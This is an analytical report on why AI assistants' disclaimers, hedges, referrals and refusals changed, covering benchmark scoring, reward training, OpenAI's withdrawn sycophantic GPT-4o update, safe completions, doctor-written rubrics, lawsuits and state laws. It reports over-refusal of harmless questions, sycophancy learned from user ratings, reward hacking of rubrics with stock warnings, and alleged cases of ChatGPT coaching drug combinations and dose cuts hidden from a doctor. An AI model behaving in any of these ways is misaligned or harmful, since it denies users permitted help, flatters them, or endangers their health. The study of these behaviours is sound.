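Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests for honesty would leave the incentive to guess on the main leaderboards in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited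 benchmarks with this kind of all-or-nothing grading, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

This argument better explains why models stop saying "I don't know" than why they stop hedging. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to "I'm not certain, but it's B". Training penalizes the hedge only if a rater or reward model scores it lower. The argument also applies less to health, where OpenAI's HealthBench gives points for suitable hedging.

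Rewarding every admission of ignorance would create the opposite problem, because models would learn to refuse questions they could answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, a new reward based on user ratings helped weaken the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward takes 0.30 off the score of a flattering reply and user ratings add 0.50. Before this stage of training, the model flatters in 10% of its replies. If beta is 0.1, training on the main reward alone reduces that to 0.6%. If the developer instead gives each reward half the weight, the main reward takes off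 0.15 and user ratings add 0.25, so flattery has a net gain of 0.10 and its rate rises to 23%.

OpenAI's trial with a small number of users was poorly suited to catching flattery. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery, and its expert testers were more concerned about tone and style.

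It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift, but the company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not estimate the effect of each change. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, promised revisions to the company's training techniques and system prompts. OpenAI later added that it would block a release over a behavioural problem even when user trials looked good.

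OpenAI reported that the withdrawn version encouraged impulsive decisions, but it published no rates of disclaimers, hedges or referrals for that version. Encouraging impulsive decisions could plausibly reduce useful referrals, though nobody has shown that it did. For example, a person who wants to stop taking a prescribed drug may prefer agreement to advice to call the doctor first.

### When refusals spread to harmless questions

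Safety training pushes models to be more cautious. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also learn to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. A parent who asks how much paracetamol would be dangerous for a toddler uses many of the same words as someone planning an overdose. If the training examples include the overdose request but not the parent's, a model that would refuse both can still earn a high reward.

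Pasch's data suggests how often this happened in ordinary use. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were about jokes, cheating in video games and other minor matters. The tool covers only certain kinds of harm, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable, but 70% is so high that the tool's gaps probably don't explain all of it.

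*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts. On these prompts, the reward is the average of two scores, one from a general reward model and one from GPT-5 mini, which checks whether the reply is a refusal. GPT-5 mini's instructions describe direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so a model could pass this check by politely changing the subject. Only the general reward model's score would discourage that.

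The general reward model, from Skywork, is also one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against doubt. Training to reduce over-refusal could therefore also reduce hedges. This is an inference from two separate studies, but it could explain why refusals and hedges fall in the same release.

### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older training as teaching the model to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made its behaviour depend on wording. For example, o3 gave detailed instructions for setting off fireworks material from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

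The new training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the reply instead of the user's apparent intention:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with safe alternatives 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. If the developer added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, and a small error in either score could reverse their order.

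Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, to isolate its effect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People then judged pairs of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. The replies were to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them innocent.

| Comparison | Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
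|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT gave broadly similar results. The controlled model became safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends and stayed about as safe on the rest. Its helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a reply with some safety education the next lowest. The human reviewers compared whole replies without this scale, so their preference for safe completions is better evidence.

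Yuan and colleagues tested prompts about crime, erotica, hate speech and private data, but not medical, legal or financial advice. We can therefore only infer that safe completions also replaced refusals in those three fields. Ford and colleagues found that plain refusals nearly disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which fits this inference, but their prompts were also meant to provoke harm.

The method could also increase referrals. Its helpfulness score gives credit for "indirect" help, such as constructive alternatives and support for the user's wellbeing. When GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks instructions, it advised the user to consult the local fire authority and work under a licensed pyrotechnician. If training has the same effect on a question about drug doses, the model would give general information and suggest asking a pharmacist instead of refusing. There would be fewer refusals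 and more referrals, but the user still wouldn't have the dose.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research beyond OpenAI that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. OpenAI's written norm followed its training. The company published its safe-completion training method in August 2025 and adopted safe completion as the Model Spec's refusal style in September.

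### Rubrics written by doctors

General ratings reward or punish a referral largely regardless of whether the patient needs one. A rubric, a list of criteria for one particular conversation, can distinguish necessary referrals from unnecessary ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns rubrics into a training reward by having a judge model check each criterion and taking a weighted sum of the results. Essential points have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. There is also a category for pitfalls.

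HealthBench already has suitable criteria from doctors, so researchers have begun to use it for training as well as testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from the doctors' criteria, each worth positive or negative points, and keeps the hardest conversations for testing. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses the part of HealthBench where doctors strongly agreed, which includes emergency referral and suitable responses to uncertainty.

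Emergency advice loses points under one invented rubric for the dizziness question and earns them under another. The first rubric is for a user who feels dizzy only on standing up. Explaining the likely cause earns 6 points, advising the user to stand up slowly earns 4, and sending them to an emergency department loses 5. An answer that gives the explanation and the advice to stand up slowly scores 10 out of 10, or 5 out of 10 if it also sends the user to hospital. The second rubric is for a user who also has chest pain. Emergency advice earns 10 points and an explanation earns 5, so an answer with only the explanation scores 5 out of 15.

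Suppose the model initially recommends emergency care in 26% of its answers to both questions. With a beta of 0.1 and rewards equal to these fractions, training would lower that to 0.2% for the first user and raise it to 99.6% for the second. Training on rubrics can therefore make referrals less frequent and more appropriate.

A model may still learn to satisfy a rubric with stock warnings. Adding "if you also have chest pain, call an ambulance" to every answer about dizziness might avoid the penalty in the first case and earn the points in the second. One such warning would be sensible, but a similar one for every symptom would be tiresome. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how training exploits rubrics. In its repeat of the analysis on HealthBench, scores rose and then levelled off, and the model largely avoided penalised behaviours. Once a model rarely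 triggers a penalty for needless referral, that penalty has little further effect on training.

These experiments show that doctors' criteria can serve as a reward. Outsiders don't know which rewards were used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or how much weight each carried, so they can't tell whether such training explains those models' referral rates.

### How well these pressures fit the record

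The 41-model audit found that disclaimers to patients fell from 31% to 2% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash. By the formula above, that fall would occur if raters preferred answers without disclaimers 58% of the time with a beta of 0.1, or 54% of the time with a beta of 0.05. A slight dislike among raters would therefore be enough to explain the fall, but Google could also have removed disclaimers from its example answers or added a direct reward for brevity. OpenAI said it aimed for fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, so a fall in that model could be deliberate.

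Ratings don't explain referrals as easily. Most models in the audit still referred patients more than 90% of the time, though users who dislike "I'm not a doctor" might be expected to dislike "see your doctor" too. Perhaps raters find referrals useful but not disclaimers. Developers may also have rewarded referrals separately, through doctors' rubrics or scores for following written rules such as OpenAI's, which accepted a referral in place of a disclaimer. Pasch's categories don't separate referrals from other content, so the votes can't be used to test these explanations.

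A developer could use a controlled comparison like Yuan and colleagues' to test whether training on user ratings changes a model's caution. The developer would train two copies of the same model, one with the reward from user ratings and one without, and ask both the same medical, legal and financial questions. Any difference in disclaimers, hedges or referrals larger than the variation between repeated training runs would come from the ratings.

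## Complaints, competition, lawsuits and laws

GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is the best-documented case of a developer making an assistant less cautious because users complained. OpenAI described the complaints, announced what it had changed, and published safety results for both the new model and its predecessor. Rival products, lawsuits and state laws also put pressure on developers, but there is usually much less evidence linking them to a particular change.

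### GPT-5.3 Instant

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded overcautious and preachy, particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant would refuse less often and moralise less before answering.

Its example is a user who wants trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help with the physics but declines to calculate anything for hitting a real target. It offers examples with made-up numbers, gives a short physics lesson, and asks whether the question is for a game or for real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and works out a maximum range straight away. The older reply is close to a safe completion, so some of the complaints were probably about safe completions, not only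 flat refusals.

None of the examples concerns health, law or money, and OpenAI gives no refusal rate for either model. OpenAI also promises "fewer disclaimers", but in the 41-model audit GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 almost never gave patients a disclaimer. Unless GPT-5.2 Instant behaved very differently, it had few sentences like "I'm not a doctor" to remove, so OpenAI presumably meant preambles like the one about archery.

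To test safety, OpenAI measured how often its models' replies stayed within its content rules in difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use. On average, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant but better than GPT-5.1 Instant. It did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, and worse than both older models on sexual content. Smaller declines on graphic violence and violent crime could be due to chance, and scores in the other categories held steady or improved.

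The decline on self-harm also appeared in new tests of long conversations, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules, so a conversation with one dangerous message in twenty would still score 95%.

The attempt to reduce refusals may have caused this decline, since a model that answers more often has more chances to write something harmful. But then we might expect a decline in most categories, which didn't happen. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model on live users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Conversations about self-harm are a small share of ordinary use, so a live trial could easily miss a modest decline.

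The health results are more detailed:

| HealthBench | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Hardest conversations | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| Criteria agreed by several doctors | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Average length of reply | 2,101 characters | 2,140 characters |

Lost hedges don't seem to explain the slight fall in the overall score. On the criteria that several doctors had agreed on, hedging improved by 4.0 percentage points in cases where no further information could remove the doubt. OpenAI had promised fewer caveats but also less "overly declarative phrasing," which would naturally produce more hedges.

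The largest decline, 10.1 points, was in seeking context before a referral. GPT-5.3 Instant was apparently worse at finding out what it needed to know before sending someone to a doctor, although it had become better at asking for missing information in general. The result doesn't show whether it made more or fewer referrals. Accuracy also fell by 5.5 points where local conditions might matter but the user hadn't made this obvious, such as when a treatment is unavailable in the user's country. Someone who had read only the announcement would probably have expected fewer hedges and not thought to check how the model decided on referrals.

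OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. On questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, it measured a reduction of 26.8% when the model searched the web and 19.7% when it didn't. Greater accuracy would make some caveats less necessary. However, both percentages are relative to an unstated rate, and OpenAI identifies the models it compared against only as "prior models".

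The comparison also may not include the version of GPT-5.2 Instant that users had complained about. OpenAI tested the latest version of each older model, and it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's response style in February.

### Earlier complaints and the benchmarks that followed

Complaints about refusals are much older than GPT-5. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt that told the model to be helpful but safe, and users soon found that the model refused harmless questions. On 7 August, Meta cited feedback from the community and recommended removing the prompt to reduce "false refusals", which it attributed partly to overly broad instructions to be cautious.

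The cause of this change is unusually clear because Meta named both the complaint and the remedy, and the remedy changed only the prompt, not the weights. Because the weights were public, anyone could run the model with and without the prompt. Röttger and colleagues did so for *XSTest*, whose safe questions include how to "kill" a computer process. With the original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Without it, the model refused fewer but still too many, so training was also responsible.

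Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 2.1, released in November 2023. When it introduced Claude 3 the following March, it acknowledged that earlier models "often made unnecessary refusals" and attributed them to a poor understanding of context. It reported that wrong refusals on *XSTest* had fallen from about 35% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 was a new generation of models, so we can't separate the effect of a deliberate attempt to reduce refusals from that of a general improvement in understanding. Anthropic presented the two as the same thing, which is plausible because a more capable model should find it easier to recognize that killing a computer process is harmless.

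Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with *OR-Bench*, the full set of 80,000 prompts from which OR-Bench-Hard is drawn. They found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a developer could no longer cite a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts as simple proof of safety.

These benchmarks turned the complaints into a score that developers could publish and improve. By 2026, the models that Jordan tested refused almost none of *XSTest*'s safe questions. But neither benchmark counts referrals or sentences like "I'm not a doctor", or focuses on medical, legal or financial advice. The benchmarks help explain why refusals fell, but they gave developers no direct reason to cut disclaimers, which fell over the same period.

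### Rival products and the market for health advice

Some developers have advertised their models' willingness to answer. When xAI announced Grok in November 2023, it promised that the model would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. This shows that xAI saw refusals as a weakness in its rivals' products, but not that the rivals changed anything in response.

The evidence from OpenAI is better. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted the chatbot to answer a wider range of questions, and *The Information* reported that the memo's aims included fewer over-refusals. Three months before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, its leadership had therefore connected a rival's success with the need to refuse less.

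The next release, GPT-5.2, complicates this account. OpenAI launched it later that December, and users found GPT-5.2 Instant too quick to refuse. Work on that model must have been nearly complete when Altman wrote the memo, which may be why it didn't reflect the new priority. GPT-5.3 Instant fits the memo much better, but when OpenAI announced it, the company credited users' feedback and didn't mention competitors. Users who complain about refusals may also be comparing ChatGPT with Gemini or Claude, so the effects of complaints and competition are hard to separate even in principle.

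Competition may also have affected safety by shortening testing. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), one of the medical suits described below, alleges that Altman hurried GPT-4o to market past OpenAI's safety procedures. It quotes Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left days after the May 2024 launch, as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's remark is evidence of commercial pressure at OpenAI, but it doesn't concern medical referrals.

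Health is an increasingly valuable market. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The lawyers in the Winters case, also citing OpenAI, put the figure at hundreds of millions a day, but the lower number comes from a specific report. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health that January. Someone who has uploaded years of medical records expects more than general information and a suggestion to see a doctor, so the product gives OpenAI a reason to make its models answer in detail.

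It also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid dangerous answers, which would damage the product and invite lawsuits. No public evidence shows that OpenAI reduced refusals or referrals to sell a health product, and the timing doesn't support such a simple explanation either. Altman's memo postponed work on health agents, and GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse on HealthBench two months after ChatGPT Health appeared.

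### The suits over medical advice

At least four lawsuits filed against OpenAI between May and October 2026 concern medical advice from ChatGPT. In each, the plaintiffs complain that the assistant was too willing to help. The accounts below are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI on 12 May over the death of their son, Sam Nelson, a college student. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* states that Nelson died on 31 May 2025 from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT coached him to combine Xanax and kratom and never suggested medical help, even though he had described signs that he was dying.

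This suit is the most relevant to drift. The family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use and that an updated model began helping Nelson with it in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI gave a different account in a statement published by ABC15, saying that ChatGPT initially refused and that further prompts eventually produced the information.

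Both could be true, and the saved conversations should help show how much each contributed. If the older model kept refusing after repeated requests and the newer one answered the first time, that would support the family's claim. If both answered after a few attempts, persistence would be the better explanation. OpenAI also told Bloomberg Law that the version Nelson used was no longer available. That matters for the risk to current users, but it doesn't address the claim that an earlier update made the model more dangerous.

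Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July. He had dizzy spells, unstable blood pressure and a history of bowel and prostate problems. His lawyers allege that GPT-4o diagnosed a nervous system disorder, told him to rest in a recliner, and advised him that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. In July 2025, it allegedly described tenderness in his groin as very likely minor. The next day he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. His doctors reportedly said his immobility had probably caused it.

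Tech Justice Law also describes a change in ChatGPT's replies. In October 2024, Winters asked why the top of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025, he asked whether his prostate test results were typical of his condition. ChatGPT answered that they were not, asked for more details and offered to help with a treatment plan, without telling him to see a doctor. His lawyers describe this as a missing disclaimer, though in the terms used here it is a missing referral.

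They attribute the loss to longer conversations. This is credible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes. But Winters used GPT-4o throughout, and OpenAI updated that model several times without changing its name, including in January and March 2025. Also, one question described a symptom and the other asked about a laboratory result. In Sharma and colleagues' test, even GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far fewer disclaimers on test results than on symptoms.

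A tester could separate these explanations by asking an earlier and a later version of GPT-4o both questions, with and without the preceding conversation. If the referral disappeared only when the earlier messages were present, the cause would be the length or content of the conversation. If it disappeared in the later version even in a fresh conversation, the cause would be OpenAI's updates. The tester would also have to test ChatGPT's memory feature, because it carried details about Winters from one conversation to the next. In April 2025, OpenAI extended the feature to draw on past chats automatically.

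OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, five months before the suit.

Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and to suspend ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited it. Ending the conversation would be a kind of refusal, replacing an emergency referral that lets the conversation continue. It might have led Winters to call for help sooner, but it could also cut off someone who needs instructions while waiting for an ambulance. To support suspending ChatGPT Health, his lawyers cite the finding that it missed more than half of emergencies, a figure based on four case descriptions.

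David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man in Washington State, brought the third suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He entered the hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

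The fourth concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died of a seizure in 2026, aged 31. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Wan had reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT designed the schedule for this reduction, and that they consider this practising medicine without a licence. Whether the reduction contributed to her death is a question for the court.

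Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, averaging more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In an exchange about another drug, an antidepressant, she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT reportedly agreed and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told *The New York Times* they had never heard. A standard referral would have been of little use, because she already had a doctor and wanted to avoid involving them. Audits with English prompts, like the one of 41 models, can't show how well ChatGPT handles the same request in Chinese.

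OpenAI's point about an older model may be weaker here. By the time Wan lost her job in late 2025, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, though subscribers could still choose GPT-4o. The logs should show which model gave her the advice.

It is too early to attribute later changes in the assistants' behaviour to these suits with much confidence. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer necessary referrals, but the model came out in May, the same month as the first suit, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before then. The Raine family's suit is more likely to have had an effect, because OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the same month and updated its model within weeks.

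### What state laws require of an answer

Four states have passed laws that affect health or mental health advice from AI. A bill in New York would also cover legal advice.

| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | In force since May 2025 | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a person |
| Nevada AB 406 | In force since July 2025 | A provider may not claim, or program an AI system to claim, that it can give professional mental health care |
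| Illinois HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic decisions or conversations to AI |
| California AB 489 | In force since January 2026 | An AI product may not imply that a licensed person is providing its health advice |
| New York S7263 | Bill, introduced in 2025 | A chatbot's owner would be liable for substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it |

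None of the four laws in force requires a general assistant to write "I'm not a doctor" or to recommend seeing one. Utah's law comes closest to requiring a disclaimer. It requires a mental health chatbot to identify itself as AI before the first use, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. But the chatbot doesn't have to say it is unqualified, and the app can display the first two notices without any change to the model's replies.

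California's AB 489 bans AI products from giving the false impression that they hold a health care licence. "As your physician, I recommend rest" would probably break the law, while "Rest for two days" probably would not, even without a disclaimer. A developer can therefore remove every disclaimer and still comply, as long as neither the model nor its advertising suggests a licence. The Turner-Scott family brought a claim under a state provision that matches this description. If that provision is AB 489, it may help the family more in seeking an injunction against OpenAI's present products than in seeking damages, because Nelson died seven months before the law took effect.

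Nevada also forbids systems specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person gave it. This clearly covers an app sold as a therapist, but it is less clear whether it covers ChatGPT when a user asks about depression. Illinois's law is similarly unclear because it defines therapy broadly but exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation in Utah, $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

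New York's bill would create a much stronger incentive to refuse, because an owner couldn't escape liability just by telling users that they are talking to an AI system. The safest course for a developer would be to give only general information or to block the question. Developers might do this before the bill becomes law, but a proposal is weak evidence of what caused any change that has already happened.

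The clearest effect so far has been on specialised apps. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked access in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. The blocking followed state borders, so the bans almost certainly caused it. There is no comparable evidence for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In the 41-model audit, conducted after all four laws had taken effect, the newer models still discussed treatments in detail and rarely gave disclaimers. But the audit used the API without giving a location, so it would have missed any restriction that the chatbot apps applied only in Illinois.

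### How to attribute a change

To connect a change with an outside pressure, it helps to know when the change happened, what the developer said about it, and what happened at developers that didn't face the same pressure.

Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. A pressure can explain a change only if it came early enough for the developer to act on it, which may take a day for a system prompt but weeks or months for a newly trained model. Several pressures may also fall in the same period. Between December 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI faced complaints about refusals, competition from Gemini and the first months of California's new law, and was also introducing a health product.

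A developer's own statement is stronger evidence, especially when it names a specific complaint, as Meta's did for Llama 2. But it shows only what the developer meant to do. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3 Instant is good evidence that complaints led the company to reduce refusals, but not that they caused the model's decline on self-harm or its decline in seeking context before a referral.

Developers also have reasons to mention some causes and not others. A company looks better saying it changed a model in response to users than in response to competition from Google. In its reply to the Turner-Scott suit, OpenAI credited mental health experts with helping it improve ChatGPT. That may well be true, but a defendant has little to gain from crediting the plaintiffs. California's courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of negligence. But since *Ault v. International Harvester*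 in 1974, plaintiffs there have been able to use them to prove a design defect under strict liability, one of Winters's claims.

The third kind of evidence can be put in numbers. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change at the exposed developer − change at the unexposed developer

Suppose that after a lawsuit over medication, the sued developer's new model gives referrals in 74% of answers to 400 questions, up from 60%. Over the same period, the rate for a rival that nobody has sued rises from 62% to 71%. The estimated effect of the lawsuit is 14 − 9, or 5 percentage points. If we treat all the answers as independent, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 14. The sued developer's entire 14-point rise could therefore be part of a wider trend. Using the same questions each time would usually narrow the interval,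 but 400 might still be too few.

The method assumes that both developers would have changed by the same amount without the lawsuit. Testing several earlier releases from each would show whether they had been changing by similar amounts. The method also requires a developer that the pressure hasn't reached, which is hard to find. A suit against OpenAI also puts pressure on Google and Anthropic. Competition affects every company in the market, so no rival can serve as a comparison for measuring its effect.

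In such cases, comparing parts of one developer's behaviour may work better. A suit over drug doses should affect answers about medication more than answers about leases. A law in Illinois should affect answers to users there more than answers to users in Indiana, given the same model and questions. Neither comparison is perfect, because developers often apply one cautious rule everywhere for simplicity.

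In the 41-model audit, disclaimers to patients fell between releases at Google, xAI, Alibaba and Moonshot. Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese companies with different users and much less exposure to American courts. Complaints about one product can't easily explain a decline at all four companies, and American lawsuits over harmful advice would probably increase disclaimers. The comparison is rough, but a shared cause is more likely, such as similar training on people's preferences or competition for the same rankings.

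The lawsuits may provide better evidence than any outside test. If they reach the stage where the parties must exchange documents, the plaintiffs can ask for OpenAI's records of what it changed in GPT-4o, when, and why. Those records could show whether OpenAI chose to reduce referrals, or noticed that they had fallen and released the update anyway.

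## How to judge whether a change is justified

Whether a change is justified depends mostly on how it affects the people who read the answers. We can't judge it by its cause, because a company can improve its assistant for commercial reasons or make it worse with good intentions. People who defend disclaimers and referrals disagree with those who want fewer of them mainly about how readers behave.

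### The case for caveats and the case against

Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at MIT, argues that people automatically trust AI-generated medical information. MIT News quotes him as saying that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust and prompt users to engage more critically". He was commenting on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google says the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Pataranutaporn objects that people see no disclaimer when they first receive the information.

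On this view, we can't expect users to work out which answers need checking. A person who could spot a mistake about a drug interaction probably wouldn't have asked. A disclaimer takes a few seconds to read, and a referral can save someone's life even when the rest of the answer is wrong.

Pataranutaporn also helped lead one of the main studies of over-trust, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated short answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Some were by doctors on a health website, and the others were by the language model GPT-3, whose answers physicians sorted by accuracy. Participants trusted GPT-3's less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers (4.06 against 3.85 out of 5, not a significant difference) and were about as willing to follow them. GPT-3 is long out of date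 and newer models make fewer errors, but that alone doesn't make people better at spotting them.

The opposite argument is based on what people want to know. *Use of ChatGPT for Urinary Symptom Management* describes 30 people with spinal cord injuries or disease. Of the 28 who wanted guidance about care, 12 had used ChatGPT to find out when to seek professional help. Some found advice such as "Seek medical advice if symptoms persist beyond 72 hours" too general to be useful.

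Critics of caveats add that people who see the same warning under every answer learn to ignore it. A referral also does little for someone who can't afford the professional. Stanford's business school sees promise in AI as a source of guidance for people who can't pay a financial adviser. Without an assistant's answer, these people may get no advice at all.

Critics also suspect that caveats protect the company more than the user. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, point out that the aims of OpenAI's April 2025 guidelines included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The researchers studied a chatbot that patients at a Chinese hospital could use before their appointments. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. They attribute the difference to liability,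 because a developer might be sued over a drug, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

Defenders of caveats can reply that a warning may protect both the company and the patient. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, so even a developer with no fear of lawsuits might well want its chatbot to warn about them. People without access to a professional also have nobody to correct a wrong answer. They may even get more wrong answers, since Stanford GSB reports that the quality of AI financial guidance varies substantially with how users word their prompts.

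Critics can reply that trusting an answer is a problem only when the answer is wrong. A disclaimer that follows right and wrong answers alike can't help the reader tell them apart. It might make people distrust both, and someone who distrusts correct advice to go to hospital could come to harm. Whether caveats are justified therefore depends largely on whether they help people tell good advice from bad or only make them warier of all advice.

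### What warnings do to trust and reliance

A warning can reduce trust without helping people decide when to rely on an assistant. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat window. The other four first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2.

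Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the group with the single line and 2.73 in the groups with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI's risks in general. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to use AI for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

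This experiment is better evidence about detailed warnings than about the short disclaimers that assistants have stopped writing. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and then comment on the whole set. Every group saw at least one warning, so the results don't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. The researchers also didn't mix good replies with bad ones, so we can't tell whether people became better at spotting bad replies or just more suspicious of all of them.

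*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this directly, but with puzzles instead of health advice. About 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

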